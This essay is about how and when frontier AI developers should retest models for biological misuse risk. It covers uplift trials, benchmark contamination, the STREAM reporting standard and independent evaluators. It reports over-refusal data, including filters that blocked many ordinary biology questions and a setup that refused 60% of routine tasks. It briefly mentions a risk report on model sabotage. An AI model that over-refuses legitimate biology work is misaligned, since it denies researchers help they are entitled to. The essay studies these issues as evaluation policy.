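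In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By September 2025, the framework instead called for a risk assessment when a frontier model was first released, and another for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. With its Muse Spark models, Meta published a further report when outside developers got access with tools, treating wider access as a reason to reassess the models.

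The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to listing what should trigger new tests. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories agree to run lighter tests at points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute, user access or available tools. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if a model's capabilities change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models. There are exceptions, including for models that have not changed.

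California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain how they decide which modifications are substantial, so the decision is largely theirs. The law also defines frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, which would exclude a small model trained on biological data. New York revised its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Neither law sets a fixed interval for biological tests.

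Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine companies up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It would be easy to prove that a company had missed a six-month deadline, but hard to prove that it had wrongly judged an update not to be "significantly more capable".

Their December 2025 review scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The review grouped continuous monitoring, which includes keeping tests up to date, under risk treatment. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have reached 54%. Risk treatment also covers safeguards and security, so these figures are only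 a rough guide to how well developers plan their retesting. The review predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which replaced the company's explicit rule with a vaguer one.

### Whether to test at fixed intervals

Anthropic's experience is the best argument against fixed intervals. Its first policy required tests every three months. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late and that the delay had let staff improve their elicitation. Even so, some of those tests lacked basic methods, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced staff to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

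A fixed testing interval can also be too long. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 came out 33 days apart, so a developer that tested only every six months could release several models between tests. If a model hadn't changed since its last test, the next round would mostly repeat work.

A model's usefulness can grow even if the developer never changes it, as users improve their prompts and tools. Suppose these improvements raise the score a model can achieve on a test by two points a month. After five months the gain is 10 points, but no update has prompted a new test. Rerunning the old test with the old prompts and tools wouldn't reveal the gain, so testers would have to use the best ones available at the time of the retest.

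A fixed deadline for new tests is also harder to dispute than a judgement about whether a model has changed enough to need them. A developer under pressure to release a model has an incentive to judge its latest gain insignificant, and outsiders usually can't check that judgement.

Anthropic objected to running every test every three months, which is a reason to treat cheap and expensive tests differently. Developers could run automated tests after every change that might affect biological ability, and compare the results with those of the last fully assessed model. They could bring in experts or human participants when the total gain passes the trigger, when a new tool or a wider release makes the old assessment a poor match, or when six months have passed since the last full assessment. The six-month deadline would matter most for a model that stays on sale unchanged while its users get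 better at using it. Developers whose models improve quickly would usually reach the trigger first.

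## Fitting quick tests and slow studies around release dates

Automated tests usually fit into the time before a release, but trials with people usually don't. Developers often release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5. Government testers can work at this speed too. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, although the main worry at the time was cyberattacks, not biology.

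Testers can gain some time by starting before training ends, as Anthropic did with several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. Early snapshots give an indication of the final results, but the finished model may be more capable, so testers still need to evaluate it.

The Active Site trial was far slower. Hong and colleagues dated their paper 237 days after the first laboratory session. The laboratory phase took 57 of those days, and four frontier models came out during it. The other 180 days followed the last session. Halving that later period would have saved three months without reducing participants' time to finish, whereas halving the laboratory phase would have saved four weeks and given them even less time. Preparing the trial also took a long time, but this doesn't make a result older, because organisers can choose the models on the day the trial starts.

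### What the studies cost

Luca Righetti, who works at METR and was one of the trial's senior authors, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Testers can rerun benchmarks on every new model for very little money. But benchmarks were most useful for ruling out danger while models did worse than experts, and models now beat experts on most new benchmarks within months.

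If each benchmark could help rule out a danger for six months before models passed it, the VCT would cost about $67,000 per useful month and LAB-Bench about $483,000. A trial whose result stayed useful for six months would cost about $317,000 per month.

This comparison slightly understates how useful benchmarks are. After models outscore the experts, a benchmark can still rank the models against each other until their scores approach the maximum, and developers need that ranking to assess relative capability. The best models still get around 40% of the VCT wrong, well over a year after its release.

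Later trials may also be cheaper than the first, because the organisers have already designed the tasks. Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed and that giving participants another model is straightforward. That is true if participants can choose freely among the models, as they could in 2025. If the organisers want a separate result for the second model, they need a third group, which means recruiting 50% more people.

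Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, is a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial took four people more than a year. If later trials take a year each and a new one starts every six months, two will always be under way, and together they will need eight such people. He expects experienced teams to work faster, but they will also face new problems, such as teaching novices to get the most out of new models and searching hundreds of pages of chats for wrong advice.

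### Trials every six months

Righetti sympathises with the view that running a trial for every release is infeasible. He proposes automated tests for every model, plus separate randomised trials about twice a year at first and more often later. The trials would measure how much models with different benchmark scores help people. Suppose novices do no better with a model that scores 45% on a benchmark, but 10 percentage points better with one that scores 65%. A developer whose new model scores 55% could then guess that it would help novices by about 5 percentage points, without running its own trial.

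That guess would be rough, because the relationship may not be a straight line. For example, novices might gain almost nothing until models stop making one crucial mistake. Extending the line to a model that scores 80% would also be risky when no trial has tested one that good.

Trials of Active Site's size would also measure the gain poorly. Suppose the true gain rose from zero in one trial to 7 percentage points in the next, while the internet group's success rate stayed at 6.6%. The measured change would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the organisers would miss the rise about four times in five. They could improve their chances of detecting it by pooling several trials.

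Pooling works only if the trials are similar. If organisers make a task easier or lengthen the training, that change, rather than the new models, may explain a larger gain in the next trial. But organisers will also want to fix the faults of earlier trials, so a reasonable compromise is to keep one or two tasks unchanged and improve the others.

### A year of releases and trials

Suppose a developer releases a new model on the first day of every second month, starting in February. Trials start on 1 January and 1 July, last two months, and use the developer's newest model at the start. The same pattern held in previous years. For each release, the table shows how much time has passed since the last laboratory session of the newest published trial, and how many models the developer has released since the one used in that trial, including the new one.

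| Release | Age if results take two months | Releases since the tested model | Age if results take six months | Releases since the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 5 months | 4 | 11 months | 7 |
| 1 April | 7 months | 5 | 7 months | 5 |
| 1 June | 3 months | 3 | 9 months | 6 |
| 1 August | 5 months | 4 | 11 months | 7 |
| 1 October | 7 months | 5 | 7 months | 5 |
| 1 December | 3 months | 3 | 9 months | 6 |

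The average age is five months if results take two months to appear and nine if they take six. In general, if a trial ends every $T$ months and its results take $w$ months to appear, the average age is

$$w+\frac{T}{2}.$$

Running a trial every three months instead of every six would therefore make the evidence only a month and a half newer on average. Cutting the publication delay from six months to two would make it four months newer and would probably cost much less.

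Organisers could save more time by sharing the main result privately as soon as statisticians have run the analysis they planned in advance, and publishing the full paper later. Governments should get the result at the same time as developers, so that somebody outside the companies knows it.

A trial's age is only a rough guide to whether its results still apply. If the June model scores about the same as the model in the January trial, on tests hard enough to show a difference, the trial is probably a fair guide to how much the June model helps novices. If the June model scores 15 points higher, the trial may already be out of date, and the developer could start a new study then instead of waiting for July.

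### Freezing or replacing the model during a trial

In 2025 the organisers gave participants new models as they came out. Participants had 12 of the 39 sessions left when GPT-5 arrived, and five when Claude Opus 4.1 arrived. If using GPT-5 from the start would have raised the success rate by 12 points, and its effect was proportional to the time available, the trial would have shown a gain of less than 4 points. The trial's result mostly reflects the models available in June.

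Freezing the model throughout a trial gives a clear result about one configuration, but the developer has to keep that version running, and by the end participants are using a model that ordinary users have abandoned. Replacing the model as soon as a better one is released is closer to what real users do, but nobody can then say which model caused the result. A developer deciding whether one model has reached a capability threshold needs a frozen version, while a government that wants to know how much AI in general is helping novices might prefer replacement.

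METR suggests a continuous trial when decision-makers need constant evidence. New participants would keep joining, and organisers would track how they do as new models come out. Hong and colleagues also want policy to rest on continuous testing of people who use AI in real laboratories. A continuous trial could avoid much of the choice between freezing and replacing the models during a study, because each participant would keep the models available on their first day while newcomers would get the latest ones.

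The difficulty is finding enough participants. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 21% takes about 78 people in each of two groups. If a new model replaced the last one every two months, organisers would need 156 new participants each time, or 936 a year, which is like running the Active Site trial without a break. They could recruit fewer people for the internet group by reusing its earlier results, as long as the tasks and the type of participant stayed the same.

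Organisers of a continuous trial might also be tempted to announce a finding the first time it looked significant. If they checked the accumulated data ten times, each time at the usual 5% significance level, they would have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Medical researchers deal with this by setting a stricter significance level for each check.

### Releases that developers can reverse

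Righetti limits his proposal to releases the developer can meaningfully reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can still add them. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He accepts that the argument fails if the developer can't undo the release, if the stakes between trials are too high, or if the next trial is too far away.

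"A few months" looks optimistic. In the calendar above, a model released on 1 February misses the January trial and waits for the July one. If results take two months, they appear nine months after that model's release, seven months after the April model's and five months after the June model's. The pattern repeats in the second half of the year. If results take six months, the waits are 9 to 13 months. Even in the faster case, the developer will have released two to four newer models by the time the result appears. If those models gave the same help, tightening the filters on only the model in the trial would achieve little, so the developer would need to strengthen the newer models' safeguards too.

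Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the help people have already received from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month of access has a one in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that would kill a million people. Over nine months, the chance is about 0.09%, which means 900 expected deaths. Misuse can therefore be very unlikely and still be too dangerous to wait for the next trial before addressing it.

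Righetti's condition fails completely for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them, so the evidence from human studies has to exist before release. Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them.

Trials of closed models could supply some of the evidence needed before an open model is released. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are six months to a year behind closed ones. A trial result that appears five to nine months after a closed model's release may be available by the time an open model of similar ability is ready, but one that takes 9 to 13 months will often be too late. The gap can also be much smaller. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b less than four months after o3, and Zhang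 reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 points lower on biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge.

A developer using this approach should compare the model in the trial with a version of its own model that has been further trained in biology and had its refusals removed. If no trial has covered a model that capable, the developer could offer its model as a hosted service while a trial runs, and publish the weights only if the result is reassuring. This would delay researchers who need the weights, but the developer could still withdraw the model, which it could not do after publishing them.

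### Adding safeguards before the evidence is conclusive

A developer can also add safeguards without waiting for a trial. METR separates when to start developing safeguards from when they have to work reliably. Teams of engineers probably needed months to build the recent filters for weapons-related content. A developer that started only after a trial with alarming results would have to suspend access to the model or leave it available without adequate protection while it built them. Using the filters early also gives developers time to find faults in them.

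This caution makes work harder for legitimate biologists. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%. The improvement supports Righetti's argument that filters get better with use, but scientists had to use the worse version first. In September Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access, which helps people at recognised institutions more than students or independent researchers, who may struggle to get approval.

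The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let $p$ be the chance that the model gives dangerous help, $L$ the expected harm per month if it does and has no safeguards, $s$ the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and $C$ their monthly cost to legitimate users. Safeguards are worth having if

$$p>\frac{C}{sL}.$$

The time until the next trial doesn't appear in the inequality, because a longer wait increases the harm prevented and the burden on biologists by the same proportion. The length of the wait therefore doesn't affect which choice is right, though a longer wait makes the wrong choice worse.

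The inequality also implies that a trial is useful only if its result could change the developer's decision. Suppose safeguards are worth having whenever $p$ is above 1%. A trial that finds no effect and lowers the developer's estimate of $p$ from 10% to 5% shouldn't change the decision, because the estimate is still above 1%. A trial too small to exclude a doubling of the success rate is unlikely to lower it below that threshold. Developers should therefore decide before a trial starts which results would lead them to tighten safeguards and which would allow them to relax safeguards.

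Developers of the most capable models may have to act without certainty for some time. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its next threshold for weapons, but repeated a warning from its previous system card that reaching the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. One reason was that the model was near or above high levels of capability on the tests Anthropic used to rule it out. Zhang quotes Anthropic's further warning that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". The threshold concerned state programmes, so more trials with novices wouldn't solve the problem. Trials with experts might help, but they are harder to run.

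David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, is more pessimistic. As Zhang recounts, he told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that no amount of investment is likely to solve this soon. His claim seems overstated for weak models but more persuasive for a model that passes nearly every biology test.

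### Keeping quick tests usable

Between trials, developers depend on automated tests, whose scores mean little if the model has already seen the questions. SecureBio therefore keeps some of its evaluation questions within the organisation and regularly compares models' scores on this holdout set with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have trained on them.

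Small holdout sets can't reliably show whether a model was trained on the shared questions. If a model scores 60% on 100 shared questions and 50% on 100 private ones, the standard error of the gap is seven points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Testers would need about 190 questions in each set for a 10-point gap to be statistically significant. The private questions might also simply be harder, which testers can check by looking for the same gap in models trained before the questions were written.

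SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters, to the files containing the questions. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any file that includes it. If a model can complete the string from only its beginning, it was probably trained on the file. Neither check works if somebody has copied the questions without the string, so SecureBio also looks for leaked tasks.

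When testers put a private question to a hosted model, it reaches the developer's servers, so the testers need an agreement about what the developer may do with it. SecureBio forbids companies from training on any part of its evaluations. It also withholds the solutions to private tests and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't target particular tasks. But a developer may then not learn which dangerous task its model has mastered, or notice a faulty question.

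Testers eventually have to replace questions that have leaked or become too easy, and this changes what the scores mean. Suppose model A gets 80 out of 100 questions right and model B gets 90, and both get the same 60 easy questions right. If the testers remove those 60, A scores 20 out of 40, or 50%, and B scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. The gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 25, although neither model has changed. Testers should therefore run several older models on the new version of the test, including the model from the latest trial with people. Otherwise, the new scores will have no connection to what people could do with a model.

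Building a replacement test takes time, so work has to begin before models saturate the old one. If the best score rises by two points a month, a new test takes nine months to build, and the old test stops separating models at 90%, testers should start when the best model reaches 72%. Errors in the answer key would lower the 90% limit, so testers would have to start earlier.

Some saturated tests are not worth replacing. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, to decide which harmful outcomes matter most, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then write evaluations. Developers could apply the same advice to their existing tests. If a test measures a skill that no longer holds attackers back, writing a harder version may take up time that specialists could spend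 on a more important test.

### Who could run the slow studies

Developers have the money and the models, but they have a stake in the result. Righetti suggests that companies could pool contributions, or that government AI institutes could run the trials. The Active Site trial is a partial precedent. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers. Each had one representative on the trial's advisory board, and the organisers consulted funders about the design without giving them authority over it. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on the results of its work and doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings from its reports. A shared programme of trials would need both rules, and each company would need to promise to provide its newest model without filters when a trial starts.

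Britain's AISI seems the strongest candidate among government bodies. Reid (2026) describes it in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* as the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating frontier models. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An AISI recruitment notice lists virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists on its chemical and biological team. A laboratory trial needs all of these people, plus the operations staff whom Righetti finds hard to recruit.

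On the same day, the government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' commitments consist of model credits, computing, access to models and technical support. Two trials at the price of the first would cost $3.8 million a year, or about 3% of the government's contribution, which Reid puts at $134 million.

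The lab could therefore afford the trials, but it may not want to run them. The Cabinet Office says the lab's first priorities are detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It doesn't mention evaluating models or running trials with people. Hindustan Times says that one of the lab's two objectives is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which goes further than the government's description.

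If the lab ran the trials, it would be judging the products of companies that supply up to two-thirds of its backing. It might be better for AISI to run them and publish the results, with the lab contributing biologists and facilities. The lab's partners include the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose experience with dangerous biology would be particularly useful for trials with experts.

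## Reporting a result with its conditions and its date

People who read a test result have to decide whether it applies to the user and the model they are worried about. They need to know which user the test represented, which version of the model the testers had and when, and how the released version differed. They also need the refusal rate, a human comparison, the uncertainty in the score, and the decision the result led to. Testers can record most of this in a few sentences at the time, but reconstructing it a year later is much harder.

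A model's name doesn't identify the version. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that the version of Grok 4.6 then available did significantly better on a test of biosecurity refusals than versions LatchBio had tested earlier under the same name. An undated refusal score for "Grok 4.6" could describe any of these versions.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, then set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only its minimum requirement. All the information has to be in one document, so a company gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. The table covers the criteria that help a reader judge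 whether a result applies.

| What the reader needs | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| User | Type of actor, route to misuse and capability of concern | Why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limitations |
| Meaning of the score | Whether it is strong evidence for or against the capability | The score ranges that matter, and whether the evaluators chose them before the test |
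| Version | Which version the testers used, and whether it is the one released | An estimate of the difference in ability, if the testers used only other versions |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how much refusals affected the result |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
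| Human comparison | People's number, qualifications, scores, time and resources | How the organisers recruited and motivated them, the uncertainty in their scores, and how their test differed from the model's |
| Conclusion | The judgement about risk and what the developer did | How much each test contributed |
| What would have changed it | Results that would have led to a different conclusion | Whether the evaluators registered these in advance |
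| Near future | How performance might improve in three to six months | Reasons, and a forecast of when a related model might reach the next threshold |

The minimum for describing the user is rather low, since "novice" could be enough to identify the type of actor. McCaslin and colleagues give a better example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate STEM degree and about $15,000, but it leaves out how much time the group has and how skilled its members are at using AI.

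The safeguards criterion could also cover where refusals came from. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, one set-up had GPT-5.5 judge whether routine biology tasks were acceptable, without doing them. The system refused 60% of the tasks. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of all the tasks before the model could decide, and the model itself refused another 20%. Without the filter, the model's refusal rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, because nobody knows what it would have done with the blocked tasks.

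A report can contain results for more than one configuration. SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities before release, with the filters off, and tested its safeguards after the limited release. In the safeguard tests, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. Readers need the configuration and date of each result, or they may treat both as results for the same system.

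STREAM has no criterion for an expiry date. The closest thing is the forecast, which has to look 12 to 24 months ahead for open models. A forecast that a model will soon improve is useful, but readers also need to know which changes would invalidate the result. The first version of STREAM is designed for benchmarks and isn't sufficient for uplift trials or red-teaming. It grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly.

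### What developers have reported

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out before STREAM did. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also asked the companies to comment. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which gave them some stake in finding it useful.

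The comparison used 23 criteria, counting alternatives such as human and automatic grading as one. For 16 of these, at least one company met the minimum on at least one test, and for eight of the 16, at least one met the full standard. No company met the minimum for the other seven. These totals make reporting look better than it was, because they combine the best parts of all three reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These reports were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little to compare.

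Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its VCT score but left out the experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores without confidence intervals. The companies could have filled these gaps by following one another's example. All three also left out information that would have taken more work to add, including example questions, full details of elicitation, and what results would have changed their conclusions.

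Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview does better on the last of these, because it gives the result that Anthropic would have treated as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. At least a third of the expert red-teamers, and no fewer than three, had to give the model the top grade for uplift, and none of them did. Anthropic doesn't say in the biological section whether it registered this threshold with anyone before the test. Its threshold for the VCT is less useful, because a model only has to match the experts' average of 22.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 48.3%.

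The card is fairly clear about which model versions were tested. Anthropic ran the red-teaming and the trials with people on an earlier snapshot without safeguards, and used automated tests to check that its relevant abilities were comparable to those of the released model. But for the VCT, the text gives no confidence interval, number of runs or example question. It refers readers to earlier cards for a description of the test, which doesn't satisfy STREAM.

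OpenAI's 2026 reporting is also more informative in some ways. The GPT-5.5 card has separate sections for outside tests by SecureBio and CAISI. OpenAI also discloses that it mostly judges GPT-5.5 Pro by GPT-5.5's safety results and tests Pro separately only in certain cases, so a reader interested in Pro has to check which results came from Pro.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 includes a dated list of corrections. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected its account of a non-biology test because the card described a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the published scores. In an entry in an earlier edition, Anthropic notes that some findings concern a previous version of the safeguards. Such lists are easy to keep, and they stop readers from applying an old finding to a changed product.

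On this evidence, the two companies have become better at identifying versions and outside tests. Anthropic has also become better at specifying which results would worry it. Reporting of uncertainty still looks weak, at least for Anthropic's VCT score.

### Two scores that nobody can rank

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT when SecureBio tested it, and Mythos Preview scored 57.4% when Anthropic tested it. The two organisations tested the models differently, so the 5.4-point gap may not mean that Mythos Preview is better.

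| Condition | GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Version | One pre-release snapshot with trained refusals | Several snapshots, including one without safeguards |
| Score reported | Average of at least ten runs | Highest score from any snapshot |
| Questions | All 322, including images | Includes images, but number not given |
| Tools | None mentioned | Search and research tools |
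| Reasoning | Highest setting | Extended thinking in most tests |
| Refusals | None | Not given |
| Uncertainty | ±0.3 points | Not given in the text |

The answer format also has to match. As Reed and colleagues point out, OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version of the VCT when they had to choose one correct answer. When SecureBio later required them to select every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, a nine-point difference that did not appear in the easier format. Anthropic probably used the harder format for Mythos Preview, since it compares the score with the experts' average on that format, but the card describes the test only as multiple-choice.

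Reporting the highest score probably explains only a little of the gap. If SecureBio's ±0.3 is a standard error over ten runs, individual runs vary by about one point. The best of five equally able snapshots, each tested once, would then score about 1.1 points too high on average. Search tools could matter more, especially if some of the answers are online.

The ±0.3 also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. It seems to describe only how much the average would change if GPT-5.5 answered the same 322 questions again. A different set of similar questions could easily move the score by two or three points, so even a perfectly matched comparison on these questions might not show which model is better at virology troubleshooting in general.

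To rank the models, somebody would have to:

- use the same questions, answer format and scoring
- give both models the same tools and comparable computing budgets
- treat refusals in the same way, preferably by testing both models without trained refusals
- choose the snapshots by the same rule and average the same number of runs
- compare the answers question by question, since some questions are harder than others for both models.

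An easier check would compare the two organisations' scores for a model that both have tested. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% with Anthropic's set-up. Suppose it scored 44%, an invented figure, with SecureBio's. If Anthropic's set-up raised Mythos Preview's score by the same amount, about four points of the gap would come from the set-up, and Mythos Preview's lead would shrink to about one point.

The scores do support the weaker conclusion that both models do much better than the experts on this test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that those experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-areas. Small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a lead of 30 points or more.

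### What to withhold

Most of the conditions of a test can be reported without revealing dangerous information. An attacker gains very little from knowing the test date or the number of runs, for example. It is harder to decide whether to publish test questions, ways around safeguards, and findings about which dangerous task a model has just learned to do.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute calls the exception "selective disclosure", which means stating a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive datasets and ways around safeguards. Participants in a discussion reported by the UK institute still considered the right balance between sharing and withholding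 an open question.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, whose statement appears in the report. Developers can also publish a question with the dangerous parts removed, as long as readers can still see how complex it is. Publishing a single example also reveals little of a private test to developers who might train on it.

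This solution depends on what the independent body states. "Experts reviewed the redacted material" would be nearly useless, because the experts might have found serious problems. The statement should describe the kind of information that is missing and whether it would change the conclusion. It should also confirm that the information is hazardous, because a developer could use safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. Anthropic does a similar check for its risk report on Mythos Preview, which concerns sabotage by the model, not biology. It gives the redacted text to internal reviewers and some external ones, and asks both groups whether the redactions are appropriate.

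### Developers who mark their own work

Even a complete report may be biased. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, who objects that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A developer can choose an easy threshold, stop eliciting too early or emphasise the most favourable score. Better reporting makes some of these choices visible, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a reason for transparency. But a company that faked its results could still satisfy every STREAM criterion.

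Developers can argue that they know their models best and are often the only ones with access before release. That is a good reason for them to run tests, but it doesn't justify making them the only judges. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims and add independence and expertise. But it recommends them only "where appropriate", and its members would presumably decide when that is.

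The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets conditions for outside assessments. SecureBio, a member that helped develop the standard, describes how it applies four of the main ones:

- **Access.** SecureBio discloses what access it had, and any shortcomings.
- **Funding and conflicts of interest.** It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses either arrangement, along with any other relevant conflicts.
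- **Control of the analysis.** SecureBio chooses the methods, interprets the results and writes its own public report. Developers see the report before publication, but only to identify confidential business information.
- **Redactions.** SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. It discloses whether a redaction materially affects the conclusions.

SecureBio publishes corrections, and it issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

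These rules protect the written report more than the test itself. The developer still decides which snapshots to provide and for how long. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week and never had a version without trained refusals. It can criticize these limits publicly, but an evaluator that also needs access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company. But the fund would need a board that developers don't control, and it wouldn't solve the problem of access to models. A legal right to test the most capable models would do more to solve that problem. Without that right, outsiders could at least repeat a few of the developer's own tests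 on the same model snapshot. A large unexplained difference would be a good reason to distrust the developer's other results.

### A statement that a reader can use

A statement can include all the necessary conditions and still be short. The example below uses SecureBio's result for GPT-5.5, but the choice of user, the conclusion and the six-month limit are illustrative and don't come from SecureBio.

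> Between 2 and 9 April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release snapshot of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, with trained refusals on and OpenAI's biological filters off. The released model may differ. Over at least ten runs of all 322 VCT questions, the snapshot averaged 52.0% (±0.3 points, excluding uncertainty from the choice of questions) and refused none. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own areas. The result applies to a trained biologist who works alone and can describe a failed experiment precisely. It does not show how much a novice would gain, or whether the biologist or the novice would succeed in a laboratory. It supports OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology, but is weak evidence about whether the model reaches the Critical level. Testers should repeat the assessment if OpenAI changes the model's weights,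 tools, computing budget or safeguards, or opens it to a new group of users. Otherwise, the result expires on 9 October 2026.
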